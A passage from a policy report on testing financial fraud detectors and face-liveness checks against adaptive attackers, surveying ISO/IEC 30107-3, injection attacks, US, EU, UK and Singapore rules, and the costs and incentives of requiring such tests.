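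Threat-led tests are also a poor fit for ordinary fraud because they check whether an attacker can break in. The driver with the padded repair bill lies on the claims form but otherwise uses it as intended, without stealing a password or entering the insurer's network. An insurer could do well in a threat-led test and still pay most of its padded claims.

### How laboratories test liveness checks

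Liveness checks are closer to fraud classifiers. The customer takes a short video, the software scores it, and the bank accepts the customer, asks for another try or sends the case to a person. A fraudster who gets through can open an account in someone else's name and use it to receive stolen money.

The main international standard for testing face-liveness checks is ISO/IEC 30107-3, first published in 2017 and revised in 2023. It covers *presentation attacks*, in which someone puts a fake in front of the camera. The fake is called an *attack instrument*, and instruments made in the same way form a *species*. Paper photographs might be one species, videos on a tablet another, and latex masks a third.

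For each species, the laboratory calculates the share of attacks that the software accepts as genuine:

attack error rate = attacks accepted ÷ attacks attempted.

It separately measures the share of genuine customers whom the software mistakes for attackers. This share corresponds to the false-positive rate, and the share of attacks the software misses corresponds to one minus recall under attack.

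The standard also requires the laboratory to report error rates by species, so that an average doesn't hide a species the software detects poorly. Suppose a laboratory tries five species 150 times each, and the software accepts six latex masks and nothing else. The overall error rate is 6 out of 750, or 0.8%, but the rate for latex masks is 4%. The worst rate, here 4%, represents the software's performance against attackers of that strength.

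Even with no successes in 150 attempts, the true success rate for that species could be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence. It could be higher if all 150 attempts used the same few masks, because one unusually good mask might succeed nearly every time.

### Levels, adaptation and what the certificate claims

ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test and report but sets no pass mark. Laboratories and certification schemes decide which error rates are acceptable. A vendor's claim that its product "complies with ISO 30107-3" therefore means little until the buyer finds out which attacks the laboratory used and how many succeeded.

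The common levels also come from laboratories rather than the standard. At iBeta, an American laboratory whose results many vendors advertise, a Level 1 attacker has about $30 to spend on materials for each species and a Level 2 attacker about $300. Other security evaluations measure the attacker's effort more broadly, with points for time, skill, equipment and knowledge of the product. Some count the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. That separation would suit fraud well, since a gang can reuse a trick once it has found one.

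When the software rejects a fake, testers can improve the mask, change the lighting or try another angle, but only within the chosen species and budget. If a laboratory makes the same kinds of fake for every product, its test is closer to a fixed-attack test than an adaptive one. A tester who first studies how the particular software recognises skin, and then builds a mask to defeat it, is attacking adaptively. The certificate alone often doesn't show which kind of test the laboratory ran.

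In 2023, NIST published tests of 82 liveness algorithms from 45 developers against nine kinds of attack. Accuracy varied widely between algorithms and between kinds of attack, which suggests that an algorithm's success in detecting paper photographs is weak evidence that it will detect masks. The algorithms were prototypes that worked from images or video alone, so the results don't show how complete commercial products would perform.

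### Injected video

A fraudster can bypass the camera with an *injection attack*, which feeds a prepared video straight into the software, for instance through a program that imitates a camera. The video might be a *deepfake*, in which AI puts the victim's face on the fraudster's moving head. A presentation test can't detect vulnerability to injection, because every attack in it passes through a real camera.

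The European standards body CEN published a specification for testing against injection, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024, and work on an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, followed. The CEN specification separates how the video gets in from what it shows, which makes sense because different defences deal with each. A check on the phone's software might detect the fake camera whatever the video contains, while a deepfake detector looks for flaws in the picture wherever it came from.

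The separation also makes the test larger. With six ways in and eight kinds of video, there are 48 combinations, and a new face-swapping program adds another six. A laboratory can't try them all in depth, so it has to choose which ones to focus on.

There is little public evidence about how certified products fail. In 2022, Sensity, a security company that sells deepfake detection, told The Verge that it had tried deepfakes on liveness checks from ten vendors and that nine were highly vulnerable. The vendors' names are not public, so outsiders can't check which products held certificates or for which attacks. There also appears to be no public register that links later break-ins to certified versions, so it is hard to know whether a certificate predicts much about real fraud.

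A successful injection attack wouldn't show that the laboratory had made a mistake, since its certificate covered only fakes held up to a camera. But the bank would still have let in an impostor, which it had bought the product to prevent. The standard for presentation tests appeared seven years before the European specification for injection, and in that time a product could have a good certificate and no tested defence against injected video.

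### How the two regimes compare

| | Threat-led test of a bank | Liveness test |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | High, within approved scenarios | Limited by the chosen species and budget |
| Repeatability | Low, since another team may find other routes | Moderate, if laboratories make similar fakes |
| Cost | Perhaps €330,000 or more on the illustration above | Probably much lower, since the test is narrow and many materials are cheap |
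| Confidentiality | Secret from most staff during the test, with only combined findings published in the UK | Vendors advertise good results and can keep quiet about bad ones |
| Pass mark | None | Set by the laboratory or scheme |
| How long the result stays valid | No expiry date for the findings, with another EU test due within about three years | Applies to the version tested, against the species tested |

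The last row is a problem for both. A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and recommends automated testing between them. The criticism applies more strongly to a fraud classifier that a bank retrains every quarter, because the bank would deploy about twelve new versions between one EU-style test and the next.

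The more freedom testers have to follow what they find, the less likely another team is to get the same result. A certifier can reduce, but not eliminate, this conflict between adaptation and repeatability by fixing the attacker's knowledge, budget and goal while leaving the method open.

### What would work for fraud classifiers

**Intelligence.** A fraud red team could begin with investigators' recent cases, as bank testers begin with real hackers' methods. But these cases include only frauds that somebody noticed. If clinics have inflated their billing codes for years without being caught, the scheme won't be in the investigators' files. The EU's option of one speculative scenario helps, and it would make sense to require at least one for fraud.

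When an outside attacker fails to get past a claims classifier, the testers could give the attacker a leg-up by revealing the list of inputs, then the thresholds, and record what each piece of information made possible. This would show which secrets the insurer most needs to protect. Testers would still need separate attackers with different levels of knowledge, because the outsider's earlier attempts would influence the later ones.

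DORA allows several firms that use the same technology supplier to test it together when separate tests could harm the supplier's other customers. Twenty insurers that buy the same claims model could similarly split the cost of a skilled red team, each paying €16,500 of a hypothetical €330,000. Each insurer would still need a shorter test of its own thresholds, rules and investigators, which the shared test couldn't cover.

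The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to use a different testing company each time, and supervisors will ask for an explanation if they don't. New testers bring different methods and have less of a relationship with the client to protect. For a fraud detector, however, rotation means that each new team has to learn the business, and it makes it harder to tell whether a better result reflects a stronger detector or a weaker team. Replaying the previous team's attacks alongside the new ones would partly solve the comparison problem.

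Attacking live systems carries over less well to claims classifiers. A bank can remove a tester's software from its network afterwards, but if it pays a false claim and labels it honest, that claim may enter the training data. It might also damage a real garage's record. Most of the testing is safer on a copy of the detector. Testers could then submit a few authorised cases to the live system to check that the copy behaves like the original, provided the bank deletes or correctly labels those cases before retraining.

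CBEST's approach to redaction also suits fraud tests poorly. The CBEST reports that reach the regulator omit server names and other technical details, but the regulator can still understand that a bank stores passwords badly. In a fraud test, the finding is often a detail, such as that claims filed after a hailstorm get paid automatically. If the report omits that detail, the certifier can't judge whether the weakness is real or the repair adequate.

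The reporting rules from liveness testing would transfer easily. A certifier could group fraud attacks into families, such as split purchases, padded bills and staged accidents, and publish recall under attack for the family where it is lowest. It could also state the attackers' budget, so that a vendor couldn't present a $30 attack as a $300 one.

The difficulty is deciding which families to include. Laboratories can list most of the ways to put a fake face in front of a camera, and even that list left out injection. Fraud methods have no comparable limit, because a gang can combine real invoices, honest-looking customers and several insurers, and every new product or payment method adds more options. In the earlier motor claims example, splitting the damage between two small claims appeared only in the second round. A certifier with a fixed list of families would have missed it unless someone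 had thought of it beforehand.

It is also harder to agree on what counts as fraud than on what counts as a face-liveness attack. A latex mask shown to a face check is always an attack, but a repair estimate that is $100 too high may be a lie, a mistake or the garage's usual price. Testers know which of the cases they invent are fraudulent, but if they invent only blatant frauds, they will overestimate how well the detector works.

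A workable test could therefore keep a list of attack families for comparing products and reserve part of the budget for attacks outside it. The two sets of results need to be reported separately. If a detector stops 90% of the listed attacks but testers find an unlisted method that succeeds half the time, averaging the two would hide the weakness that a fraudster would use. The certifier can add the new method to the list for the next product and still reserve part of that test for unlisted attacks.

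## What financial and AI rules now require

As of the end of 2026, no rule in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or Singapore appears to require a bank or insurer to test its fraud detector against an adaptive attacker. The EU's threat-led penetration test comes closest because its attackers adapt, but a bank can leave its fraud detector out of the test. Otherwise, regulators mostly expect firms to check that a model predicts well on recent data. A few also expect the model to resist attack, but do not prescribe how to test this.

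These expectations differ in legal force. A firm that breaks a law can be fined. Supervisors in some countries also count ignoring guidance against a firm, even though guidance isn't law. A voluntary framework affects only the firms that adopt it.

### The new American guidance on bank models

For fifteen years, American banks checked their models against guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators withdrew it and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The Federal Reserve published the replacement as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published it in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

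The new guidance covers models, which it defines as complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes fixed rules with no such theory behind them, as well as generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". Suppose a bank's detector combines a set of decision trees, a rule that blocks any card with five orders in a day, and a language model that reads customers' explanations. Only the trees fall under the guidance, though a thief has to get past all three and may find the language model easiest to fool. For the excluded parts, the regulators refer banks to their general risk management.

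The guidance lists several kinds of test for tree-based models, but none involves attacking the model. *Out-of-sample* testing uses cases the model didn't learn from, and *out-of-time* testing uses cases from a different period, normally a later one. Banks may also compare the model with alternatives and check the quality of its data. Validators then examine whether the design makes sense, compare predictions with actual outcomes, and monitor changes in products, clients or market conditions.

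Out-of-time testing captures some adaptation by thieves, but they were adapting to the old model, not the one being tested. Suppose a bank's old model mainly flagged orders above $200, so thieves moved to smaller ones. The bank trains a new model on last year's payments and tests it on this year's. This year's frauds are mostly small, and the new model catches them. When it goes live and blocks their small orders, the thieves try something else, and the test didn't measure how well the model handles that change.

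Comparing predictions with outcomes has the problem of late and missing labels described earlier.

A bank that wanted to run an adaptive test could cite the guidance in support. The regulators recommend "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts with enough independence and standing to get things changed. A competent red team fits that description. They also recommend more rigorous oversight for models that affect large portfolios or help to manage financial risk, and a detector that screens every card payment probably qualifies. The bank's own validators could use these recommendations to argue for a budget, but nobody can use them to make the bank run the test.

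### What an examiner can do about a weak model

The Federal Reserve and the OCC both state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says in its summary that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. The difference is probably small, because a footnote in the guidance all three share keeps the regulators' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of models.

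An examiner who learns that a bank has never attacked its own detector can't criticise it for departing from the guidance. If thieves have been draining accounts for a year and the bank has done nothing, the examiner can call that unsafe. This power is most useful after losses have begun, but an adaptive test is meant to find the weakness before then.

The old guidance was also formally non-binding and didn't require banks to attack their models, but it did tell them to check how a model behaved over a range of inputs, including conditions outside ordinary expectations. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the old guidance had banks review each model at least once a year, while the new guidance sets no interval. A yearly review would have examined only about one version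 in four of a detector that the bank retrains every quarter, but it gave validators a regular occasion to ask for an adversarial test.

The regulators also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which excludes the great majority of American banks unless their models are unusually complex or widespread. Smaller banks therefore get less guidance, even though they are likely to buy a detector instead of building one and so to know less about how it works. For vendor products, the Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may never see the code, the data or the method, and describes it as sound practice to understand the product and monitor its results. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the new text no longer explicitly requires banks to plan for a vendor's failure.

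More may follow, since the OCC said in April that the regulators would publish a request for information on models and AI "in the near future". Such a request collects opinions and imposes no requirements. The request was still only planned in June, according to *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report published by CNA, and it doesn't seem to have appeared by mid-November. The FDIC has published its own request, which FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology.

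### Generative systems and bank examiners

The language model in the example above is still subject to supervision. On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI. Fraud detection is one of the uses it covers. A footnote leaves ordinary predictive models under the April guidance, so the framework applies mainly to generative systems and agents.

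Under the OCC's framework, controls should become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, and technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. By this standard, a system that can release a payment held for suspected fraud deserves more attention than one that only adds a note to the file. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* identifies systems that can release held payments as a likely target for examiners.

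Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework recognises the limits of validating a system only once, since a new prompt or a vendor's update may later change its behaviour. Steptoe also lists prompt injection among the security concerns for agents. An examiner could cite either point when asking what a bank has done about attackers who keep trying.

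If the bank answered that it had done nothing, it wouldn't have broken any rule. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no requirements or new supervisory expectations. The extent, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how important the use is. The OCC tells examiners that it doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

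An examiner's questions can lead a bank to change its practices even when no rule requires it. CNA, citing unnamed sources, reports that AI now comes up in every bank examination and that supervisors have asked about vendors, human oversight and "kill switches". It lists lending, identity checks and sanctions screening as higher-risk uses, but not fraud detection, perhaps because supervisors see it more as a protection than a danger.

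### A voluntary framework with 230 objectives

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework is a more detailed American document. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, publishes it with the government's backing. It adapts NIST's general AI framework to banks, insurers and investment firms. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* announced it in February 2026.

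KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) describes how it works. KPMG helped to write the framework and sells advice on using it. A firm first fills in a questionnaire that places it at one of four stages of AI adoption, called Initial, Minimal, Evolving and Embedded. The stage determines how many *control objectives* apply, from 21 at the first stage to all 230 at the last. A control objective is a policy, process or step that reduces a risk. The 230 fall under NIST's four headings:

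| Heading | Control objectives |
|---|---|
| Govern | 81 |
| Map (describe the system and its setting) | 47 |
| Measure | 59 |
| Manage | 43 |

Adversarial testing fits best under the Measure function of NIST's framework. That function includes an item on evaluating and documenting a system's security and resilience, and NIST's companion playbook suggests red-team exercises as one way to do this. The financial version of the framework builds on the same items. Its reference guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, but KPMG stresses that these are illustrations. Two banks could meet the same security objective with very different evidence, one from a month-long attack by outsiders and the other from a much lighter test.

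The stages also create an incentive to buy AI rather than build it. KPMG describes a firm at the Embedded stage as letting AI make autonomous decisions with sensitive data or internal models, while a firm at the Evolving stage has no internal models and keeps AI out of critical decisions. A bank that builds its own detector and declines payments automatically clearly belongs at Embedded, the last stage. A bank that buys the same detector from a vendor might place itself at Evolving, one stage lower, and drop some of the objectives, although a thief can attack either detector. The questionnaire also covers third-party AI and how critical the data are, so a careful bank would avoid this mistake, but each firm assesses itself.

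Documents like this framework go out of date quickly. Its reference list includes SR 11-7, which the regulators withdrew about two months after the Treasury's announcement.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers evasion, the attack that matters most here. Article 15 requires *high-risk* systems, which are subject to the Act's heaviest duties, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered components, inputs designed to make the model err (evasion), and attacks that extract confidential information.

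The article does not clearly require adaptive testing. It requires resilience, which a developer can hardly show without testing the system against some kind of attack. But it sets no threat model, number of attempts or attack success rate that would count as failure, so a developer who ran a fixed list of known attacks could claim to have taken appropriate measures. Technical standards may eventually fill in these details.

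Article 55 of the EU AI Act expressly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk, to conduct and document adversarial testing. The legislators could have written the same duty for high-risk systems but didn't. Even Article 55 doesn't specify that the attacks must adapt.

It is also unclear whether ordinary fraud fits the wording. A hacker who tampers with an insurer's model is plainly an unauthorised third party, but a policyholder who pads a repair bill is authorised to use the claims form, though not to lie on it. The better reading is probably that the lie falls under "inputs designed to make the model err", since the harm is much the same however the input reaches the model, but a vendor's lawyer could argue otherwise.

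For high-risk systems in credit, insurance and public benefits, the developer normally carries out the conformity assessment alone and then declares that the system complies. Article 15 therefore would not produce a certificate from an outside body.

### Why most fraud detectors fall outside the Act

All of this applies only if a detector is high-risk, and most aren't. An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(b) covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain how the Commission would apply both points.

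The exception in 5(b) applies only if fraud detection is the system's main intended use. The Commission's typical example is a tool that spots forged identity cards, payslips or bank statements in credit applications. Such a tool stays outside 5(b) even if the lender later uses its output to judge creditworthiness. Anti-money-laundering systems don't qualify for the exception, because other EU laws govern them, but they still fall outside 5(b) unless they also help to assess creditworthiness.

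The exception makes a difference mainly for lenders, who use the same application form for both the fraud check and the credit decision. A detector that screens card payments would fall outside 5(b) even without the exception, because it doesn't judge whether the cardholder can repay a loan.

The main-use test also gives vendors a reason to emphasize fraud detection when they describe their products. Suppose a lender buys one program that scores each applicant for forged documents and for the risk of default. Under the Commission's approach, the program may fall outside the high-risk rules if the vendor presents it as a fraud tool that also helps with credit decisions, but the rules apply if the vendor presents it as a credit tool that also catches forgeries. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission says that a system's main purpose is irrelevant and that one listed purpose is enough to make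 it high-risk. The final text would be clearer if it explained how the two statements fit together.

Insurance claims classifiers fall outside point 5(c) of Annex III to the EU AI Act for reasons that depend on the type of insurance. Point 5(c) doesn't cover motor or home insurance. It covers life and health insurance only for deciding whom to insure, on what terms and at what price. The Commission treats claims management as outside its scope, including systems that check whether a claim is valid or how much to pay. Point 5(c) has no exception for fraud, so a fraud feature built into a life insurer's pricing system is high-risk along with the rest of that system. Point 5(c) doesn't apply if the insurer runs the fraud check as a separate system.

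Applied to particular detectors, the draft gives these results:

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Card-payment fraud detector | No | It doesn't assess creditworthiness |
| Forgery check on loan applications | No | The fraud exception applies |
| Credit score with a minor fraud feature | Yes | Fraud detection isn't the main use |
| Motor claims fraud detector | No | Only life and health insurance count |
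| Health claims fraud detector | No | Handling claims is neither risk assessment nor pricing |
| Life insurance pricing with a built-in fraud feature | Yes | Point 5(c) has no fraud exception |
| Fraud flags on applications for public sickness benefit | Yes | A flag affects access to a public benefit |

The last row shows that the Act treats public and private claims differently. Suppose someone forges a doctor's certificate and sends it both to a public authority, to claim sickness benefit, and to a private insurer that covers lost income. Both use the same classifier and send flagged cases to a person. The public authority's system is high-risk, and the Commission explains that a flag leads to more scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The private insurer's flag can have the same effects, but its system isn't high-risk because the Commission treats the annex as an exhaustive list and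 private claims aren't on it.

The Commission looks at what a system is for, so adding a human reviewer doesn't change whether the high-risk rules apply to a bank's system or a benefits office's.

The duty to withstand attack therefore depends on how much a wrong decision could hurt the applicant, not on how often people attack the system. The Act imposes no such duty on payment detectors, which thieves probe constantly, but it does impose one on a small housing office that screens applications for fraud. This makes sense for a law about safety and fundamental rights, because the bank bears much of the loss from fraud and already has a reason to prevent it. The Act's silence on payment fraud therefore does not imply that payment detectors are robust.

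### Later dates and older systems

The fraud exception is part of the Act, so the final guidelines can clarify but not remove it. The "main use" test is the Commission's interpretation and could still change.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, including credit, insurance and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as toys and lifts.

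The European Commission notes that systems financial firms put into service before the duties begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly. A lender could install a credit model with a fraud feature in November 2027 and run it for years without complying. For the systems that need repeated testing, it is hard to say whether quarterly retraining counts as a significant change. Retraining the same kind of model on newer cases looks like routine maintenance, but it can introduce a weakness that the previous version didn't have.

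Other EU laws still bind these firms. Large banks face the penetration tests already described, and payment firms have a numerical limit on fraud. Under the 2018 technical standards for payments, a firm may skip the extra identity check on an online card payment of up to €100 only if fraud makes up no more than 0.13% of the value of such payments. For payments of up to €500, the limit is 0.01%. A firm that exceeds its limit for two quarters in a row must stop skipping the check.

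This rule uses results against real criminals, who certainly adapt, and vendors can't choose ones who are easy to stop. But the fraud rate depends on how many criminals try as well as on how many the detector stops. If half of them move to another bank, the rate falls by about half even though the detector is no better. The rate is also known only after customers have lost money.

### Insurance supervisors

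In the United States, the states regulate insurance. Their regulators' association, the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and roughly half the states have since issued it. In the bulletin, regulators remind insurers that existing laws on unfair trade and claims practices apply to decisions made with the help of AI. They also set out what they expect in an insurer's written AI programme, which should cover every stage of a policy, including claims and fraud detection.

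The bulletin's guidance on testing focuses on errors, bias, unfair discrimination and loss of accuracy through drift, all of which hurt honest customers. It does not list manipulation by dishonest customers who study the model. The bulletin also says insurers should do due diligence on vendors and, where appropriate, secure rights to audit them. An insurer could use those rights to arrange a test attack on a detector it has bought.

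The NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool lets examiners check such programmes, mainly by asking insurers questions. Its pilot was due to run until September. The pilot can show whether insurers understand the questions and whether the answers help examiners, but not whether a claims detector stops a padded bill, because nobody submits one as a test. Examiners could also ask whether an insurer has any record of attacks on its fraud model. Learning that it has none would be useful, and adding the question would take almost no effort.

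In August 2025 EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, published an opinion on the governance of insurance AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. Most claims detectors fall into this group. The opinion is based on existing insurance law and covers data, records, fairness, explanations, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the opinion, insurers should do more where the possible harm is greater.

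EIOPA's opinion is addressed to national supervisors and doesn't bind insurers directly. It gives supervisors a basis for asking how an insurer knows that its detector is robust, but it doesn't provide a threat model. Two years after publication, EIOPA plans to review how supervisors have applied the opinion. Until then, a Dutch insurer and a Spanish one could face very different demands for the same product.

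### The UK and Singapore

British regulators have mostly kept to general principles. Since May 2024, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied a set of model risk principles to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The principles cover fraud models as well as capital models, and they include independent validation and regular monitoring. Unlike the American guidance of 2026, they are supervisory expectations, and a bank that falls short can expect its supervisor to raise the matter. They don't require banks to test a model by attacking it. The Financial Conduct Authority proposed no new AI rules in October 2026.

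Britain relies more on liability. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. This gives firms a strong reason to test their fraud detectors, and they can choose how. Vendors don't reimburse customers, so they have less reason to test unless their contracts with banks pass on some of the loss.

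The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. They would apply to all financial institutions, which would have a year to prepare after the authority finalises them. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, and match their testing to the rating. The authority's guidelines aren't law, but it can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm's overall risk.

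### The regimes side by side

The last column concerns fraud and claims detectors only.

| Regime | Scope | Legal force | Testing required or expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | Non-generative models, mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets | Not binding, and no criticism for departing from it | Tests of predictive performance, with no adversarial testing listed |
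| OCC examiner framework, November 2026 | Mainly generative systems and agents | Creates no requirements | Depends on the consequences of failure, with no compulsory attack |
| Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework | Any financial firm that adopts it | Voluntary | Security is one of its topics, and the firm chooses the method |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems, which excludes most fraud detectors | Binding, from December 2027 for credit, insurance and benefits | Resistance to evasion and poisoning, with no adaptive test specified |
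| EU penetration-testing rules | Selected large financial firms | Binding | Adaptive attacks on the firm, which may not reach the detector |
| EU payment standards | Payment firms that want to skip extra checks | Binding | No attack, but a limit on actual fraud |
| NAIC bulletin and evaluation tool | Insurers in participating US states | Guidance on existing law, and questions for examiners | Errors, bias and drift, with no adversarial testing |
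| EIOPA opinion | Insurance AI outside the high-risk list | Addressed to supervisors | Robustness in proportion to risk, with no adaptive test specified |
| UK model risk principles | Banks that use their own capital models | Supervisory expectation | Independent validation, with no adversarial testing required |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | All financial institutions | Would be guidance that affects a firm's risk assessment | Testing in proportion to risk |

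## Should certification require adaptive testing?

No regulator, legislature or standards body appears to have taken a position on whether certificates for fraud detectors should depend on adaptive tests. The case for requiring them has to draw on evidence that people gathered for other purposes, and it needs five premises:

1. Fraud detectors face attackers who adapt.
2. Fixed-attack tests overstate protection against those attackers.
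3. Adaptive tests are reliable enough to support a formal decision.
4. Firms' own incentives don't already secure such testing.
5. The benefits of requiring it exceed the costs.

Fraudsters clearly react to declines, but most of the public evidence that they systematically search for thresholds comes from companies with an interest in the answer. Defences that stopped nearly every attack on a fixed list against image and language models often failed against adaptive attacks, and some loan models failed even when attackers could make only realistic changes. An adaptive test can prove that a weakness exists, but a clean result depends heavily on who did the testing, which is the weakest point in the case for requiring such tests.

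A certifier who claims that a detector resists fraudsters should base that claim on an adaptive test, because a fixed test can't support it. A certifier who ran only a fixed test could still truthfully state that the detector stops a named list of attacks, and nobody would have to buy either certificate.

The case for a *mandate*, a rule requiring firms to have their detectors tested this way, depends on the last two premises as well. It also depends on a premise missing from the list, that a mandate works better than the other things a regulator could do about fraud for the same money.

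### Do firms already have reason enough?

Banks lose money when they refund defrauded cardholders, as do insurers when they pay padded repair bills. Both employ people to reduce these losses, and those people know far better than a regulator which frauds cost the most. If an adaptive test would save a firm more than it costs, the firm should buy one without being required to.

Let L be the losses that a test and the resulting repairs would prevent in a year, b the share of those losses that the firm bears, and T the yearly cost of testing and repairs. Let D be the part of the prevented fraud that simply moves to other victims. The firm gains from testing if b·L > T, while everyone taken together gains only if L − D > T. A mandate therefore does some good only when

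b·L < T < L − D.

A card issuer might have €40 million a year in fraud losses, of which it bears 90%. If testing costs €330,000 a year, the figure used earlier to illustrate a bank penetration test, and leads to cheap repairs that cut fraud by 5%, the issuer saves €1.8 million a year before those costs and needs no mandate. There seems to be no public survey of whether large issuers run such tests. If they don't, they may be missing a good investment, or they may have reason to think that testing would cut fraud by much less than 5%.

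Firms probably don't care much about fraud losses that all of them share, because they can pass these on to customers through fees and premiums. But an insurer that cuts fraud while its rivals don't can keep the saving or use it to undercut them, so it still has an incentive to reduce fraud. That incentive is much weaker when the customer bears the loss directly.

Displacement can give a strong firm too much reason to test, because the firm saves money even if the thieves it stops move to weaker firms. If a €330,000 test prevents €1 million of fraud at a bank that bears all its losses, the bank gains €670,000. But if €800,000 of that fraud moves elsewhere, the test stops only €200,000 of fraud overall, and everyone together is €130,000 worse off.

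Some firms attract far more fraud than others. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports that payment firms outside Britain's 14 largest banking groups received scam money at a rate 41 times higher than those groups, relative to the value of payments. This doesn't prove that fraud moved to these firms from elsewhere, because scammers may have preferred firms with lax account checks from the start. It does suggest that some of the firms that would benefit most from adaptive testing are among the least able to afford it.

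### What happened when British firms had to pay

The most useful evidence on incentives comes from the British rule described earlier. It makes the sending and receiving firms share the cost of refunding customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. In these authorised push payment (APP) scams, the sending bank's detector can stop the payment, and the receiving bank's detector can spot the account that collects it. Until October 2024, refunds depended largely on a voluntary code. Its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while most other firms refunded only 17%. The firms that received the stolen money generally paid nothing.

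Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, compared the first year of the rule with 2023. The value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The changes below are in the value of scams relative to each firm's payments.

| | Five firms with the highest rates before the rule | Five firms with the lowest rates before the rule |
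|---|---|---|
| Scam money received | Down 52% to 94% | Down by at most 23%, with no fall at some firms |
| Scam money sent | Down 43% to 88% | Between a 36% fall and a 64% rise |

This pattern would fit the threat of paying having made firms act, but part of it could also be due to some firms having an unusually bad 2023 and then returning to normal. The interviews help distinguish these explanations. One firm that had stayed outside the code said the new exposure led its chief executive to order a review, followed by new machine learning models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Firms in the code more often said that the rule had sped up existing plans.

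Frontier Economics had no unaffected firms for comparison, because the rule took effect for all firms at once. It also counted only scams that victims reported within six months, which leaves out many investment scams. It concluded that the rule caused at least part of the fall. The regulator, the PSR, attributed the whole fall to the rule in its own announcement.

This evidence partly supports premise 4 and partly weakens it. Many firms could have improved their controls a lot while someone else bore the loss, which supports the premise. But once they had to pay, they made improvements without any rule about testing. They mostly added monitoring, specialist staff and outside fraud tools, and Frontier's summary doesn't mention any firm attacking its own detector. A supporter of a mandate could argue that liability therefore fails to produce adaptive tests. A sceptic could reply that fraud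 fell without them, which seems the stronger argument for payments. An insurer already bears the full cost of a padded claim, so regulators can't strengthen its incentive by shifting liability to it.

Liability also tends to fall on the bank or insurer rather than the vendor. Suppose twenty small insurers use the same model, each loses €1 million a year to fraud, and a €330,000 test would cut each one's losses by 5%. Together they would save €1 million, but no single insurer would pay €330,000 to save €50,000, and each would prefer another to pay. The vendor could pay for the test and raise its price, but buyers who can't tell a demanding test from an easy one have little reason to pay more.

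American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) puts the usual cap on a vendor's liability at 12 months of fees. It cites no source, and contracts surely vary. Under such a cap, an insurer that pays €60,000 a year for a model and loses €400,000 through a flaw in it could recover at most €60,000 from the vendor.

Premise 4 therefore looks sound for models that many firms share, and doubtful for a large card issuer with its own detector. It is unclear whether the premise holds for a large insurer that built its own, because the insurer bears its losses but may never learn how large they are.

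### What a mandate would cost

Nobody has measured how much fraud an adaptive test prevents, so there is no direct evidence for premise 5. To break even, a €330,000 test would have to cut fraud by 0.8% at the issuer with €40 million of fraud and by 33% at a small insurer with €1 million.

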